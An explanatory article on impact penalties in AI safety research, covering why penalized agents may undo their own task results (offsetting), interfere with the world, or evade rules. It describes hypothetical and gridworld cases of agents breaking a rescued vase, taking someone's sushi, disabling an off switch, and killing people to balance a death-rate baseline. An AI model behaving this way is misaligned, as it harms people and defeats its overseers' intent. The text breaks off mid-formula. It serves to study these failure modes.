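# Why an AI agent penalized for side effects may undo the results of its own task

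## What is an impact penalty?

An impact penalty is an amount that a designer subtracts from an AI agent's reward in proportion to how far the world has departed from a comparison state. AI safety researchers developed it to reduce side effects. These are changes an agent makes to its surroundings while pursuing its goal, which nobody asked for but its instructions didn't rule out. Most of the technical work is in reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a system learns how to act from numerical rewards.

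### Rewards, and what they leave out

The textbook *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026) describes the usual form of reinforcement learning. At each time step, the agent observes the state of its environment and chooses an action. The environment then moves to a new state and returns a reward, which is a number. The agent's policy is its rule for choosing actions, and learning means finding the policy with the highest expected total reward over time. Later rewards normally count for less, because each is multiplied by a discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, once for every step of delay. With γ at 0.99, a reward of 50 a hundred steps away counts as about 18 now.

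Research on side effects usually adds a special action, the no-op, with which the agent does nothing for one time step. *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability* (Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues, 2018) defines the no-op as having the same effect as turning the agent off for that step.

The agent acts only to maximize its total reward, so the reward function has to cover everything the designer cares about, but designers mostly write down just the task. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah et al., 2016) describes a robot that earns reward for moving a box across a room, with a vase of water in its way. If the reward depends only on the box, the robot will probably knock the vase over. The designer can add a negative reward for knocking over vases, but the robot might also short out an electrical socket or damage the walls, and in a large environment it may not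 be feasible to identify every such disruption in advance. Leaving something out of the reward makes the agent indifferent to it, so the agent will accept a great deal of damage to it in exchange for a tiny gain on the task.

Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2020), in *Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks*, connect this with the frame problem, an old puzzle in artificial intelligence about how to specify everything that an action does not change. They observe that designers usually patch the reward by hand each time the agent misbehaves. This is tedious and does not address side effects that nobody has yet foreseen or noticed.

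An impact penalty replaces the list with a general penalty for changing things. *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects* (Lindner, Matoba and Meulemans, 2021) divides the reward that a designer would ideally write into a task part and an environment part, which covers how the agent should treat everything else. The task part is relatively easy to get right because the designer built the agent for that task and has thought about it, so most omissions occur in the environment part. People have already arranged their surroundings largely to suit themselves, so a rule against disturbing things is a coarse approximation of the environment part. Amodei and colleagues similarly argue that side effects should be negative on average, because they disrupt a status quo that may reflect human preferences. Since this argument is only about the average, any particular change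 could still be good or bad.

### The penalized reward

In their 2018 paper Krakovna and colleagues write the total reward at time step t as

r(sₜ, aₜ) − β · d(sₜ₊₁; s′ₜ₊₁)

Here r(sₜ, aₜ) is the task reward, which specifies what the agent should achieve. It depends on the current state sₜ and the action aₜ that the agent takes there, which leads to the next state sₜ₊₁. The baseline s′ₜ₊₁ is the state that the designer compares with sₜ₊₁ to measure impact. The deviation measure d expresses the difference between these two states as a number, and the weight β sets how much reward the agent loses per unit of deviation. When β = 0, there is no penalty and the agent pursues only the task reward.

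Two examples from the same paper show what the weight β is for. In one, an agent has to get from point A to point B as quickly as possible, and a vase stands on the shortest path. In the other, an agent has to make an omelette, which requires breaking some eggs. Both agents would by default do something irreversible, but only the first can complete its task without doing so, by taking a little longer. A well-chosen β makes the penalty larger than the small gain from breaking the vase but smaller than the large gain from making the omelette.

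Suppose that walking around the vase reduces the agent's reward by 1, that making the omelette adds 50, and that breaking the vase and breaking the eggs each produce a deviation of 0.5, which is penalized once. With β at 1, the penalty for breaking the vase is 0.5, which is less than the 1 unit of reward lost by walking around it, so the agent breaks the vase. With β at 200, the penalty for breaking the eggs is 100, which is more than the reward of 50, so the agent doesn't make the omelette. Any β between 2 and 100 gives the behavior the designer wants in both cases.

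The deviation is the same for the vase as for the eggs, so the weight separates them only by how much task reward the agent would lose by leaving each alone. Much of the later trouble follows from this. The reward that depends on a change is often a good guide to whether the designer wants it, but not always. If the vase stands in a narrow passage that is the only way to the stove, the agent will break it along with the eggs at any β below 50, even if the owner would rather have kept the vase and gone without breakfast.

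A designer could instead forbid certain changes outright. Krakovna and colleagues consider this too rigid for a general rule because a constraint against ever making the starting state unreachable would rule out the omelette, however high its reward. A penalty is more flexible, but the designer has to choose its weight, β. In their experiments, they tried eight values from 0.1 to 300 and kept the one with the best average score on a separate performance measure, which represents the designer's true preferences and which the agent never observes. This is reasonable in a toy environment, where the experimenters can write down such a measure, but a designer who could do so elsewhere would have little need of the penalty. For their 2020 method, Krakovna and colleagues used a less demanding rule and chose the highest weight at which the agent could still complete its task.

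Gradually lowering the penalty weight from a high value can also be dangerous. In *Low Impact Artificial Intelligences*, Armstrong and Levinstein (2015) imagine a designer who starts with a weight so large that the system does nothing, then lowers it in small steps until the system does something useful. A million steps might have no effect and the next might make the system dangerous, skipping useful behavior entirely, because nobody knows how wide the safe range is or whether there is one. *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (2026) instead adjusts the weight while the agent runs, and obtains guarantees on the long-run rate of undesirable outcomes.

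### Baselines and deviation measures

A designer can choose the formula's baseline and deviation measure separately. Three baselines for comparison with the present world are common in the literature. The starting-state baseline is the world as it was when the agent began work. The inaction baseline is the world as it would be now if the agent had done nothing from the start. The stepwise baseline is the world as it would be now if the agent had taken all its earlier actions but done nothing in place of its last one.

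Suppose a kitchen robot starts at nine o'clock, with a sink full of dirty dishes and a loaf of bread on the table. By noon, someone in the household has eaten the loaf, and the robot has just washed the last dish. In the starting-state baseline, the dishes are dirty and the loaf is whole. In the inaction baseline, the dishes are dirty and the loaf is gone. In the stepwise baseline, the loaf is gone and only the last dish is dirty.

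Authors differ slightly over what doing nothing means. Armstrong and Levinstein compare with a world in which nobody ever managed to turn the system on, while Krakovna and colleagues compare with one in which the agent is present and takes the no-op at every step. Lindner and colleagues remark that these worlds can differ, because an agent's mere presence may influence its environment. Neither world actually occurs, so the comparison state has to be predicted. In the 2018 experiments, the researchers supplied a perfect model of the no-op's effects.

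A deviation measure is the rule that turns the difference between the actual state and the baseline into a single number. It might count altered features of the world, or track how far the agent's options have changed. Any such measure depends on a judgment about which changes matter. Amodei and colleagues give the example of a spinning fan, which can be described as a constant part of the environment or as constantly changing. *Low-impact agency* (Naiff and Goel, 2023) repeats a case in which a system works out that its actions have nudged the Earth very slightly, and that this will shift the orbits of the planets within a billion years. If the measure is the mass displaced, killing every human being would count as a far smaller change.

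### Where the idea came from

Armstrong and Levinstein, at the Future of Humanity Institute in Oxford, considered very powerful systems. A spam filter could meet its goal by shutting down the internet, and a system with the goal of curing one person's cancer could meet it by killing her and destroying all her cells. The standard response was to add safety clauses to the goal, with more of them as the system grew more powerful. Armstrong and Levinstein instead proposed keeping the system's total effect on the world small. They gave it the utility U = u − μR, where u is the goal, R is the penalty for impact and μ is the penalty's weight. They also wanted u to have an upper bound that is fairly easy to approach, so that no enormous gain on the goal could outweigh an enormous impact. To give impact a well-defined baseline, they imagined that the signal that turns the system on travels through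 an unstable gas and has a tiny chance of failing. The baseline is the world in which the signal fails. Their paper is dated 2015, but later work generally cites it as 2017.

Amodei and colleagues brought the problem into mainstream machine learning in 2016, using a cleaning robot as their example instead of a superintelligence. One of their suggestions was an "impact regularizer", a penalty on change to the environment. They considered measuring change from the initial state, which they called very naive, and then from the state that would result if the robot acted very passively. They noted that passivity is hard to define, because a robot that suddenly stops while carrying a heavy box may do more harm than one that keeps going. They offered their suggestions as starting points for research and reported no experiments.

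Krakovna and colleagues, then at DeepMind, added experiments in a 2018 paper. Earlier methods checked whether the agent could still return to its starting state. By that test, breaking a hundred vases is no worse than breaking one, since neither is reversible. Their alternative measures how many states of the world the agent has made harder to reach. They also separated the baseline from the deviation measure, so that researchers could trace bad behavior to one or the other.

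In *Conservative Agency*, Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019) proposed a similar penalty for a different reason. They argued that designers will get rewards wrong and correct them later, which is futile if the agent has already broken expensive equipment. The agent should therefore preserve its ability to pursue other goals, since one of them may be the correct one. Their method, attainable utility preservation, penalizes any change in how well the agent could do on a set of auxiliary goals. It worked in several small test environments, even when they generated those goals at random. The same paper introduced the stepwise baseline, and a later version of the 2018 paper adopted a variant of it. In 2020 Krakovna and colleagues argued that one reason to care about side effects is that people may later want the agent to do something else in the same environment. For example, an agent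 that has broken the vase cannot later put flowers in it.

The basic scheme has changed little since then. *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (2026) describes research on side effects as typically setting a baseline, often one in which the agent does nothing, and penalizing deviations from it.

### The requested outcome is also a change

The deviation measure applies to the whole difference between the world and the baseline, and no term in the formula separates out the part that somebody asked for. Armstrong and Levinstein acknowledge that people want low negative impact rather than low impact, and that the penalty covers all impact only because nobody can define the negative kind in advance. Amodei and colleagues likewise allow that a side effect everyone likes is no reason for concern.

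For small tasks the designer can often compensate for the problem through the choice of β, as with the eggs, but the problem is still visible. In most of the small environments that Turner and colleagues used, the agent earns a reward of 1 for reaching a goal square, and the episode then ends. The agent can make no further progress on any auxiliary goal after that, so finishing the task is penalized as a total loss of ability. The agent's net reward for success is 1 minus the penalty weight. That is 0.33 at the default weight of 0.67, and at any weight above 1 the agent never goes to the goal.

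The penalty conflicts directly with tasks that require a large impact. Armstrong and Levinstein suppose that an asteroid is heading for Earth and that people ask a single low-impact system to aim the laser that would deflect it. The system will not do it, because a world that survives is very different from one that does not. They doubt that a better weight on the penalty would always help. People might report and discuss the fact that the system had done anything at all, and this might affect economic policy or the development of AI. In some cases, then, the system can only do nothing or have a large impact.

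Refusal is easy to notice, but a harder case arises when the reward is large enough for the agent to go ahead. Lindner and colleagues point out that people often set a task for the sake of its consequences, but a designer can rarely attach a reward to each one. For example, the designer of an agent that cures a disease would probably reward the cure. The people who survive will then work, travel and have children. The task reward does not cover these effects, but a penalty with an inaction baseline counts them all, because they are departures from the world in which the agent did nothing. The agent may then gain by counteracting the results of its own success, which researchers call offsetting.

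## Why would an agent undo what it was asked to do?

An agent has a reason to undo its own work when it receives the task reward once but keeps losing reward for as long as the result lasts. Some undoing is welcome, such as when a robot leaving a room closes the door it opened, but undoing the result of the task works against the task's purpose.

### The vase on the conveyor belt

The standard example is a small simulated world from the 2018 paper by Krakovna and colleagues. A conveyor belt carries a vase one square to the right after every action the agent takes, and the vase breaks if it reaches the end. The agent receives a reward of 50 for taking the vase off the belt, and moving doesn't reduce its reward. The run lasts 20 steps. The designer wants the agent to take the vase off and then stay put.

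An agent with no impact penalty has no reason to undo the results of its task. Krakovna (2018), in *AI Safety*, explains that she and her colleagues designed this world to expose bad incentives that a penalty might introduce, so an agent without one should behave correctly. Any failure therefore comes from the penalty.

Now suppose the designer adds a penalty with an inaction baseline. In the baseline, nobody touches the vase, so it rides to the end of the belt and breaks. In the actual world, the agent takes the vase off at its third step and collects 50. The two worlds now differ, at first because the vase is beside the belt instead of on it, and later because it is whole instead of broken. The agent loses β · d at every step while they differ. If the agent puts the vase back on the belt, it keeps the 50. The vase then travels to the end and breaks, so the actual world matches the baseline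 again and the penalty stops.

Suppose β · d is 1 for each step on which the vase's situation differs from the baseline. An agent that keeps the vase safe from step 3 to step 20 is penalized 18 times and ends with a total reward of 50 − 18 = 32. An agent that returns the vase soon enough to be penalized only 3 times ends with 50 − 3 = 47. The best policy under this reward is therefore to rescue the vase and then destroy it. Learning selects whole policies by their total reward, so returning the vase is part of the agent's policy from the start rather than a change of plan partway through.

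In her 2018 post, Krakovna also called this behavior overcompensation and attributed it to the deviation measure. A distance is symmetric, so it penalizes an agent as much for saving a vase as for breaking one. The later version of the paper instead attributes the behavior to the baseline. The incentive arises only when the vase breaks in the baseline and the measure counts the intact vase as a deviation. *Designing agent incentives to avoid side effects* describes the measure as a filter on the baseline's properties, which can weaken an incentive that the baseline creates.

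For example, a measure might count only the states that the agent can no longer reach at all. The agent can still put a rescued vase back, so the penalty is zero and there is nothing to offset. But if the measure also counts how long each state takes to reach, the rescue incurs a small penalty, because the baseline world already contains a broken vase and the agent would need several steps to produce one. In the experiments, that penalty was enough to make the agent put the vase back.

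### When undoing pays

Once the agent has collected its reward, it can leave the result alone or undo it. Let d_keep(k) be the deviation k steps later if it leaves the result alone, and d_undo(k) the deviation if it starts undoing it now. Let C be whatever reward the agent gives up by undoing, for instance through effort or delay. Undoing pays when

β · Σₖ γᵏ [d_keep(k) − d_undo(k)] > C

The left side is the total penalty the agent avoids, with later penalties discounted by γ. In the vase example without discounting, this is 18 − 3 = 15. Moving does not reduce the agent's reward, so C is zero. The agent would return the vase even if doing so reduced its reward by 14 units.

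The reward of 50 is not part of the condition, and raising it to 5,000 would not change the comparison, because the agent has already received the reward either way. The time remaining matters a great deal, since an agent with three steps left gains nothing from a return that takes three steps, but one that will run for years can avoid years of penalties. If undoing loses the agent nothing, any lasting deviation, however small, is enough reason to undo it.

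An agent may do a task only because it can undo it later. Suppose the agent runs indefinitely with γ at 0.99. A penalty of 1 per step forever then adds up to 100, discounted to the moment of the rescue. If the agent could never put the vase back on the belt, rescuing it would bring 50 − 100 = −50, and the agent would do nothing. Because it can put the vase back, the agent expects about 47 and rescues it. A designer who checks only that the agent earned its reward might not notice the broken vase.

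The penalty doesn't have to recur at every step for this to happen. Griffin, Skalse and colleagues (2022), in *All's Well That Ends Well*, study a penalty whose size depends only on the agent's final impact. As Naiff and Goel present it, the agent loses reward at each step that moves it further from the baseline and regains reward at each step that moves it closer. With an inaction baseline and no discounting, rescuing the vase would subtract 1 and returning it would add 1 back. The agent would finish with 49 if it kept the vase and 50 if it let the vase break before the end. This incentive is much weaker than the 15 units above, but if movement is free, it is still enough to make the agent undo the rescue.

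Naiff and Goel also point out that the original action may predate the penalty. For example, a robot might work in a house for a year without an impact penalty before its owner installs one that compares the house with how it would be if the robot had never acted. The robot would then have a reason to reverse as much of that year's work as it can, and the penalty would not include any harm done by the reversal.

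### The cured disease

Putting a vase back on a belt plainly reverses the task, but an agent can also offset its work while leaving the requested result in place. For example, in *Low impact*, a page on Arbital, an online encyclopedia of AI alignment, the AI safety researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky considers an agent told to cure cancer with minimum impact. He measures impact as the expected distance between the outcome of the agent's policy and the outcome of a policy that amounts to doing nothing. The agent has to minimize that distance while still curing cancer.

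If the agent's model includes the global death rate, curing cancer moves that rate away from its baseline. The agent can move it back by keeping annual deaths as high as they would have been without the cure. Yudkowsky describes the worst version, in which the agent kills as many people as the cure saves.

A small calculation with invented round numbers shows how this follows from the formula. Suppose that 60 million people would die next year without the agent, 10 million of them from cancer. Write c for cancer deaths and o for deaths from everything else, both in millions, and let the penalty be

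β · |c + o − 60|

The constraint fixes c at zero. If the agent cures cancer and does nothing more, o stays at 50 and the penalty is 10β. The penalty falls to zero only when o reaches 60, which means ten million additional deaths from other causes. (The example ignores the fact that people who survive cancer later die of something else, which would change the gap from year to year but not the direction of the incentive.)

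In this example the agent leaves the cure in place. Anyone who checked whether cancer was gone would find the task complete, and no rule protecting the cure would have prevented the deaths.

The incentive depends on the decision to measure a total. Suppose the designer measures the two kinds of death separately, with a penalty of

β · (|c − 10| + |o − 50|)

Curing cancer now adds 10β to the penalty whatever else the agent does. Any extra death from another cause increases the penalty, so killing ten million people would raise it to 20β, and the agent no longer has an incentive to kill. But suppose the designer then adds total mortality back as a third term, since it seems sensible to monitor. The penalty is 20β whether the agent only cures cancer or also kills ten million people, so the agent is indifferent. If the designer gives total mortality slightly more weight than the other terms,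 killing again gives the lower penalty.

### Reversing, canceling and balancing

An agent can get back to the baseline in three ways. It can reverse the requested change, as when it puts the vase back on the belt. It can leave the change in place but cancel its consequences. Or it can balance a total by changing another quantity until the sum is what it would have been without the task.

Yudkowsky's example of canceling is an agent that has to paint all cars pink. People would normally notice, and on the Arbital page he imagines the agent obscuring their vision to prevent this while leaving the cars pink. Curing cancer would also have further effects, including patients noticing that they are well, hospital incomes falling and the world's population rising. An agent could cancel some of these by hiding from patients that they had been cured.

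He also describes a case in which the total is a probability. People use an AI system in a plan to reduce the chance that some other AI destroys the world. If the plan works, its impact is enormous, so the system has a reason to raise the risk elsewhere until the overall probability is back where it started. The penalty also gives it a reason to carry out its part in whichever way is least likely to work, in which case it needs no separate offsetting action.

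All three behaviors can occur with the vase. Which of them lowers the penalty depends on what the deviation measure records:

| What the measure records | Its value in the baseline, once the vase has broken | What the agent can do to match it |
|---|---|---|
| The vase's position and condition | In pieces at the end of the belt | Put the vase back on the belt |
| Whether this vase is intact | Broken | Put it back, or smash it where it stands |
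| The number of intact vases in the room | One fewer than at the start | Put it back, smash it, or break a different vase |

A designer might forbid reversal by deducting 50 whenever the vase goes back on the belt. This works with the measure in the first row. With the measure in the second row, the agent can smash the vase on the floor, which undoes the rescue without breaking the rule. If the designer forbids that too, an agent with the measure in the third row can break a different vase. Each rule removes one way of lowering the penalty, and the agent switches to the best one left. Yudkowsky calls this pattern the nearest unblocked neighbor. When a designer rules out a plan, the agent's next-best plan may be a similar one that falls just outside the rule.

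A designer could list all the consequences of a task in a room with a few vases. The consequences of curing a disease are harder to list because they continue through everything the survivors do. Yudkowsky extends the worry even to an agent that controls its own programmers' behavior.

A more detailed measure helps against balancing. When it tracks each vase separately, breaking a second one registers as a new deviation. But it also registers more of the task's consequences, and the agent can gain by canceling each of them. Naiff and Goel describe a proposal from Armstrong and Levinstein to track billions of features of the world, such as the air pressure in Dhaka and the closing price of the Shanghai stock exchange. A cure for cancer would surely move share prices. An agent with this penalty would have a reason to push them back, even though nobody who asked for the cure wanted share prices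 to stay the same.

A coarse measure can also lead to harm when an agent never offsets anything. Lindner and colleagues describe an AI system that runs a chemical plant and loses reward in proportion to the mass of waste the plant releases. Some reactions produce harmless waste and others produce toxic waste. The system favors whichever reaction gives the least waste for its output, even if most of that waste is toxic. As with the count of deaths, the harm can rise while the measured quantity falls.

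Krakovna told the podcast AXRP (2021) that an impact measure probably can't be both useful and independent of human values. She suggested putting information about human preferences into the measure's features or into the weights on the options it compares. Those weights can matter a great deal. In the mortality example, a slightly heavier weight on total deaths was enough to make killing people the better option.

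### Would a different penalty weight help?

The designer can also change the penalty weight, β. In the vase example, let d be 1 while the vase is safe. The agent then gets 50 − 18β for keeping the vase, 50 − 3β for returning it to the belt and 0 for doing nothing. Returning it is best when β is between 0 and about 16.7, and doing nothing is best above that, so no positive weight makes the agent rescue the vase and keep it.

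A heavier penalty gives the agent a stronger incentive to return the vase. The agent gains 15 by returning it at β = 1 and 45 at β = 3, where keeping the vase has also become worse than never rescuing it. With several of the measures, the agent put the vase back even at the best penalty weights that Krakovna and colleagues found.

A lighter penalty can stop the agent from undoing its work if undoing takes effort. Suppose that returning the vase to be destroyed takes effort worth 3 units of reward. The agent then leaves the vase alone when 15β is less than 3, or β is below 0.2. But the same β also has to prevent all the other side effects. Imagine a second vase in the agent's path, which nobody could repair and which would count as an equal deviation for the same 18 steps. The penalty for breaking it is 18β, which is less than 3.6 when β is below 0.2. That is little more than the effort of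 returning the first vase, and the agent would break the second one to avoid effort worth 4 units of reward.

In Yudkowsky's version of the cancer case, the penalty's weight, β, makes no difference as long as it is above zero. The cure is a fixed constraint, so the agent has nothing to trade against the penalty, and the same policy minimizes the deviation at any such weight. The result is much the same if the cure is a reward instead and β is lowered. Once the penalty is too small to deter the agent from curing cancer, the agent picks the way of curing it that has the smallest penalty, unless that way loses more reward than it saves in penalty. A cure would change the death figures for decades, so even a small penalty could add up to more than the reward lost by offsetting the change.

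A designer may also have a good reason not to lower the weight. Lindner and colleagues quote a suggestion by Turner and colleagues that the weight loosely expresses how far the designer thinks the task reward may be wrong. On that reading, a designer with serious doubts about the reward should choose a high weight. With an inaction baseline, a high weight also increases what the agent gains by undoing the task, even when the designer specified the task correctly.

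## How do the baselines trade offsetting against interference?

Changing the baseline can make the agent keep the rescued vase, which no penalty weight can do under an inaction baseline. The vase is whole in the world's starting state, so if the designer measures impact from that state, the agent gains nothing by letting the vase break. But the world also changes for reasons unrelated to the agent. If the agent loses reward for those changes too, it has a reason to prevent them without being asked, a behavior researchers call interference.

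### The sushi belt

Krakovna and colleagues built another conveyor-belt world to show interference. This belt runs through a sushi restaurant and carries a dish one square to the right after each of the agent's actions. A hungry person at the end eats the sushi when it arrives. The agent gets a reward of 50 for reaching a goal square, which ends the run. One route to the goal leaves the dish alone, and another, equally long, goes through the dish's square and pushes it off the belt.

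The task has nothing to do with the sushi, so without a penalty the agent has no reason to prefer either route. A penalty could compare the agent's options with those it had at the start, when the sushi was uneaten. Once the person eats the sushi, every option involving it disappears, so the agent would lose as much reward as if it had destroyed the sushi itself. If the agent pushes the dish off the belt, many of those options remain. The routes are equally long, so even a very small penalty would make the agent take the person's food.

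The same thing can happen wherever the world changes by itself. Turner and colleagues give the example of a clock, whose moving hands would count as a deviation. Naiff and Goel leave the starting-state baseline out of the rest of their review because they doubt that anyone would want an agent to keep the world from changing.

### A definition of interference

Krakovna told AXRP that for a while she could explain interference only by example. The 2020 paper by Krakovna and colleagues gives a formal definition. It uses a baseline policy π′, which represents what the agent does by default, such as taking the no-op at every step. The task reward is set to zero, which leaves only the term that the designer added to discourage side effects. Call this term r_aux. It could be a penalty, such as −β · d. Starting from state s₀, a policy π then has the value

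W(π) = E[ Σₖ γᵏ r_aux(sₖ) ]

where sₖ is the state after k steps and E stands for the expected value. There is an interference incentive if some policy π_int satisfies

W(π_int) > W(π′)

In other words, an agent without a task should have no way to do better than its default.

The inaction baseline never creates an interference incentive in a predictable world. If the agent does nothing, the world matches the baseline at every step, so the deviation is always zero, the lowest it can be. The stepwise baseline avoids the incentive for a similar reason, since replacing the last action with a no-op changes nothing if that action was already a no-op. The starting-state baseline does create the incentive. In the sushi restaurant, an agent that does nothing loses reward when the person eats, and it can lose less by taking the dish.

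The definition does not cover offsetting, because an agent without a task never rescues the vase and so has no rescue to undo. A penalty can therefore create no interference incentives and still make an agent with a task save the vase and then break it.

Chance events make the baseline harder to define. Krakovna and colleagues imagine a room where, 10 percent of the time, someone walks in and knocks over a vase. The agent should not interfere when that person walks in, and should not break the vase itself the other 90 percent of the time. Averaging the two cases gives a poor baseline for both. In a simulation, the designer could give the baseline run the same random seed as the agent's run. The seed is the number that determines the simulated chance events, so the person would walk in during both runs or neither. The researchers say it is unclear how to do this outside a simulation.

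### Losing reward once or repeatedly

Turner and colleagues introduced the stepwise baseline so that the agent would not keep losing reward for a single action. To see the difference in the vase example, suppose that β is 1, the run lasts 20 steps, and the deviation depends only on whether the vase is whole. If the agent does nothing, the vase breaks at step 6. The agent can take the vase off the belt at step 3 and receive a reward of 50. If it then puts the vase back, the vase breaks at step 9.

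Suppose the designer adds an inaction rollout to the stepwise baseline. The rollout predicts what will follow from a state if the agent does nothing from then on. An action then has a deviation of 1 if it changes whether the vase will eventually break.

| What the agent does | Starting-state baseline | Inaction baseline | Stepwise baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rescues the vase and keeps it | 50 | 50 − 15 = 35 | 50 − 1 = 49 |
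| Rescues the vase and puts it back | 50 − 12 = 38 | 50 − 3 = 47 | 50 − 2 = 48 |
| Does nothing | −15 | 0 | 0 |

With the stepwise baseline, the agent loses 1 for the rescue, because the vase would have broken if it had done nothing at that step. From the next step on, the baseline includes the rescued vase, so leaving it there adds no penalty, but putting it back would add another. Keeping the vase is the best policy at any positive β below 50.

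The starting-state baseline also makes the agent keep the vase, but only because the agent would otherwise lose 15 for a breakage it did not cause. The agent would rescue the vase even without the reward of 50. The designer happens to want the vase rescued, but in the sushi restaurant the same incentive makes the agent take someone's food.

Turner and colleagues connect each baseline with an assumption about what people have already arranged to suit themselves. The starting-state baseline makes sense if they have arranged the present state of the world that way, and the inaction baseline makes sense if they have set up processes that will lead to good outcomes without the agent. The stepwise baseline assumes that those processes keep adjusting to what the agent does, as people do.

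Both the inaction and stepwise baselines also depend on what doing nothing leads to. Krakovna and colleagues describe an agent driving along a winding road, where doing nothing at any moment means a crash. The stepwise baseline therefore includes a crash, which would spill any coffee in the car, so the agent loses no reward for spilling it. Lindner and colleagues add that the inaction baseline has the same problem if the agent takes over a car that is already moving. Following the road might be a better default, but the designer would need a different default for each kind of task. In the discussion of a post that Flo summarized for the Alignment Newsletter, Turner suggested training a simpler policy as the default. Krakovna argued there that a baseline describes what happens by default, whether or not it should happen, so that the agent does not lose reward for effects it did not cause.

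Naiff and Goel describe a compromise between the two baselines. The agent chooses a policy for the next τ steps, compares it with doing nothing for those steps, then starts again from wherever it ends up. It can gain by offsetting within each window, but it has no reason to reverse anything from an earlier window. A window of one step gives the stepwise baseline, and a window as long as the whole run gives the inaction baseline. They argue that reversing old changes is more dangerous than offsetting within a window, because other people may have made decisions that depend on those changes.

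### Three ways to measure the deviation

The table above used a measure that recorded only the condition of one vase. Krakovna and colleagues wanted measures that work without a list of important objects, so they looked at which states of the world the agent can still reach. The reachability of state y from state x is

R(x; y) = max E[γᵣᴺ]

where N is the number of steps from x to y, and the maximum is over all the policies the agent could follow. The discount γᵣ makes distant states count as less reachable. At 0.99, a state three steps away has a reachability of about 0.97, and a state the agent can never reach has a reachability of 0. If γᵣ is 1, which the researchers call undiscounted, distance doesn't matter, and in a predictable world every state scores either 1 or 0.

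Write s for the actual state and s′ for the baseline. The unreachability measure is

d = 1 − R(s; s′)

It depends only on how hard it would be for the agent to get from the actual state to the baseline state. Relative reachability covers every state x instead:

d = average over x of max(R(s′; x) − R(s; x), 0)

This is how much less reachable the average state is than it would have been in the baseline. The maximum with zero removes any gains in reachability, which the researchers call truncation. Attainable utility replaces the states with a set of reward functions:

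d = average over r of |V_r(s′) − V_r(s)|

Here V_r(s) is the maximum discounted reward the agent could collect from state s if r were its goal. Because of the absolute value, gains count as much as losses. Designers can also truncate the attainable utility penalty so that it counts only losses, or make relative reachability count gains as well.

Krakovna and colleagues illustrate relative reachability with a room that contains two vases. The room has four possible states, one for each combination of whole and broken vases, and the agent can reach all four from the starting state. After it breaks one vase, it can reach only two, so the undiscounted deviation from the starting state is 2/4, or 0.5. After it breaks both, it can reach only one, and the deviation rises to 0.75. Unreachability is 1 in both cases.

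### The 2019 gridworld results

In the 2019 version of their paper, Krakovna and colleagues tested every baseline with every measure in small simulated grid worlds. Their agents used tabular Q-learning, which stores an estimated value for each action in each state and updates it from experience. Each agent trained for 10,000 runs, exploring less and less over the first 9,000 and not at all in the last 1,000. The researchers scored the final 100 runs from 0 for the bad behavior, such as taking the sushi or putting the vase back, to 1 for the desired behavior. They averaged the results over 20 random seeds.

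The score reported for each penalty in each world is the best one across eight values of the penalty weight β. A score of 0 is therefore strong evidence against a penalty, because none of the eight weights prevented the bad behavior. A high score means only that at least one weight worked.

With the stepwise baseline, every measure did well in both worlds. The inaction baseline also gave near-perfect scores with the sushi, and the starting-state baseline did well with the vase. The failures were in the other two combinations:

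| Deviation measure | Sushi, starting-state baseline | Vase, inaction baseline |
|---|---|---|
| Unreachability, discounted | Leaves the sushi | Puts the vase back |
| Unreachability, undiscounted | Leaves the sushi | Keeps the vase |
| Relative reachability, discounted, losses only | Takes the sushi | Puts the vase back |
| Relative reachability, discounted, gains and losses | Takes the sushi | Puts the vase back |
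| Relative reachability, undiscounted, losses only | Takes the sushi | Keeps the vase |
| Relative reachability, undiscounted, gains and losses | Takes the sushi | Puts the vase back |
| Attainable utility, discounted, losses only | Takes the sushi | Sometimes keeps the vase |
| Attainable utility, discounted, gains and losses | Takes the sushi | Puts the vase back |

Agents with no penalty scored 0.8 with the sushi and 0.98 with the vase. The lower sushi score makes sense, because an agent without a penalty has no reason to avoid the route through the dish. The mixed result for attainable utility is probably not a real success, because Krakovna and colleagues suspect the learning process had not settled on a final policy.

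The agent penalized for unreachability also left the sushi alone, but only because taking it could not reduce the penalty. The belt never runs backward, so the agent can't return to the starting state whatever it does, and the penalty is always at its maximum. Krakovna told AXRP that this was an artifact of the small world. But people can hardly ever restore an exact earlier state of the real world either, so the same measure would probably have no effect there.

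Unreachability did worse in a third world, where the agent had to push a box out of its way. One push sends the box into a corner for good, and another leaves it where the agent can still move it. Neither push lets the agent return to the starting state, so unreachability did not discourage the worse push with any baseline, while relative reachability and attainable utility discouraged it. Krakovna and colleagues concluded that the best combinations were either of these two measures with the stepwise baseline, and undiscounted relative reachability with the inaction baseline.

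### Would the escape from offsetting work for a cure?

Undiscounted relative reachability with truncation avoided offsetting even with an inaction baseline, because an agent that can still put the vase back has lost no options. Discounting removes this protection, because at a discount of 0.99, needing five steps to break the vase lowers the reachability of the broken state from 1 to about 0.95. Counting gains in reachability does too, because an intact vase gives the agent options that it wouldn't have in the baseline.

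The escape is unlikely to work as well for a cured disease. To avoid any penalty, the agent would have to be able to bring about every state it could have reached without the cure, including those in which the disease is still spreading. A powerful agent might keep that ability. But it would then lose reward for destroying the last samples of the pathogen, or for publishing the recipe so widely that nobody could suppress the cure, so the penalty would favor a cure the agent could undo.

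Offsetting can return if the agent is about to lose the ability to withdraw the cure. Suppose it can withdraw the cure this year but not next year, when every hospital will have the recipe. Withdrawing it now avoids a permanent loss of options and the resulting penalty. If the loss has already happened and the agent can't recover any of it, undoing the cure gains nothing. But an agent that foresees such a large penalty may refuse to release the cure at all. These conclusions follow from the formula, but the vase experiment does not test them because its agent can put the vase back at any time after the rescue.

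Truncation, which counts only losses, has another drawback. Krakovna and colleagues also tested a world where an off switch ends the run before the agent reaches its goal, unless the agent disables the switch. With the inaction baseline, relative reachability and attainable utility both let the agent disable the switch when they counted only losses, but not when they counted gains too. An agent that stays on has more options than one that is turned off, and truncation ignores the extra options. So the version of relative reachability that escaped offsetting failed this test. But counting gains can hinder the agent from making changes that people want, according to the DeepMind Safety Research blog.

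### The attainable-utility experiments

Turner and colleagues tested baselines in five small worlds of their own. Offset is a version of the vase task in which the agent earns 1 for saving the vase. In Interference, the agent has to reach a goal square without stopping a pallet that is moving toward a person. They compare the behavior tested in Offset to building a car in a factory and immediately taking it apart, and the behavior tested in Interference to getting in the factory workers' way.

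Their penalty for an action a in state s is

Σᵢ |Qᵢ(s, a) − Qᵢ(s, ∅)|

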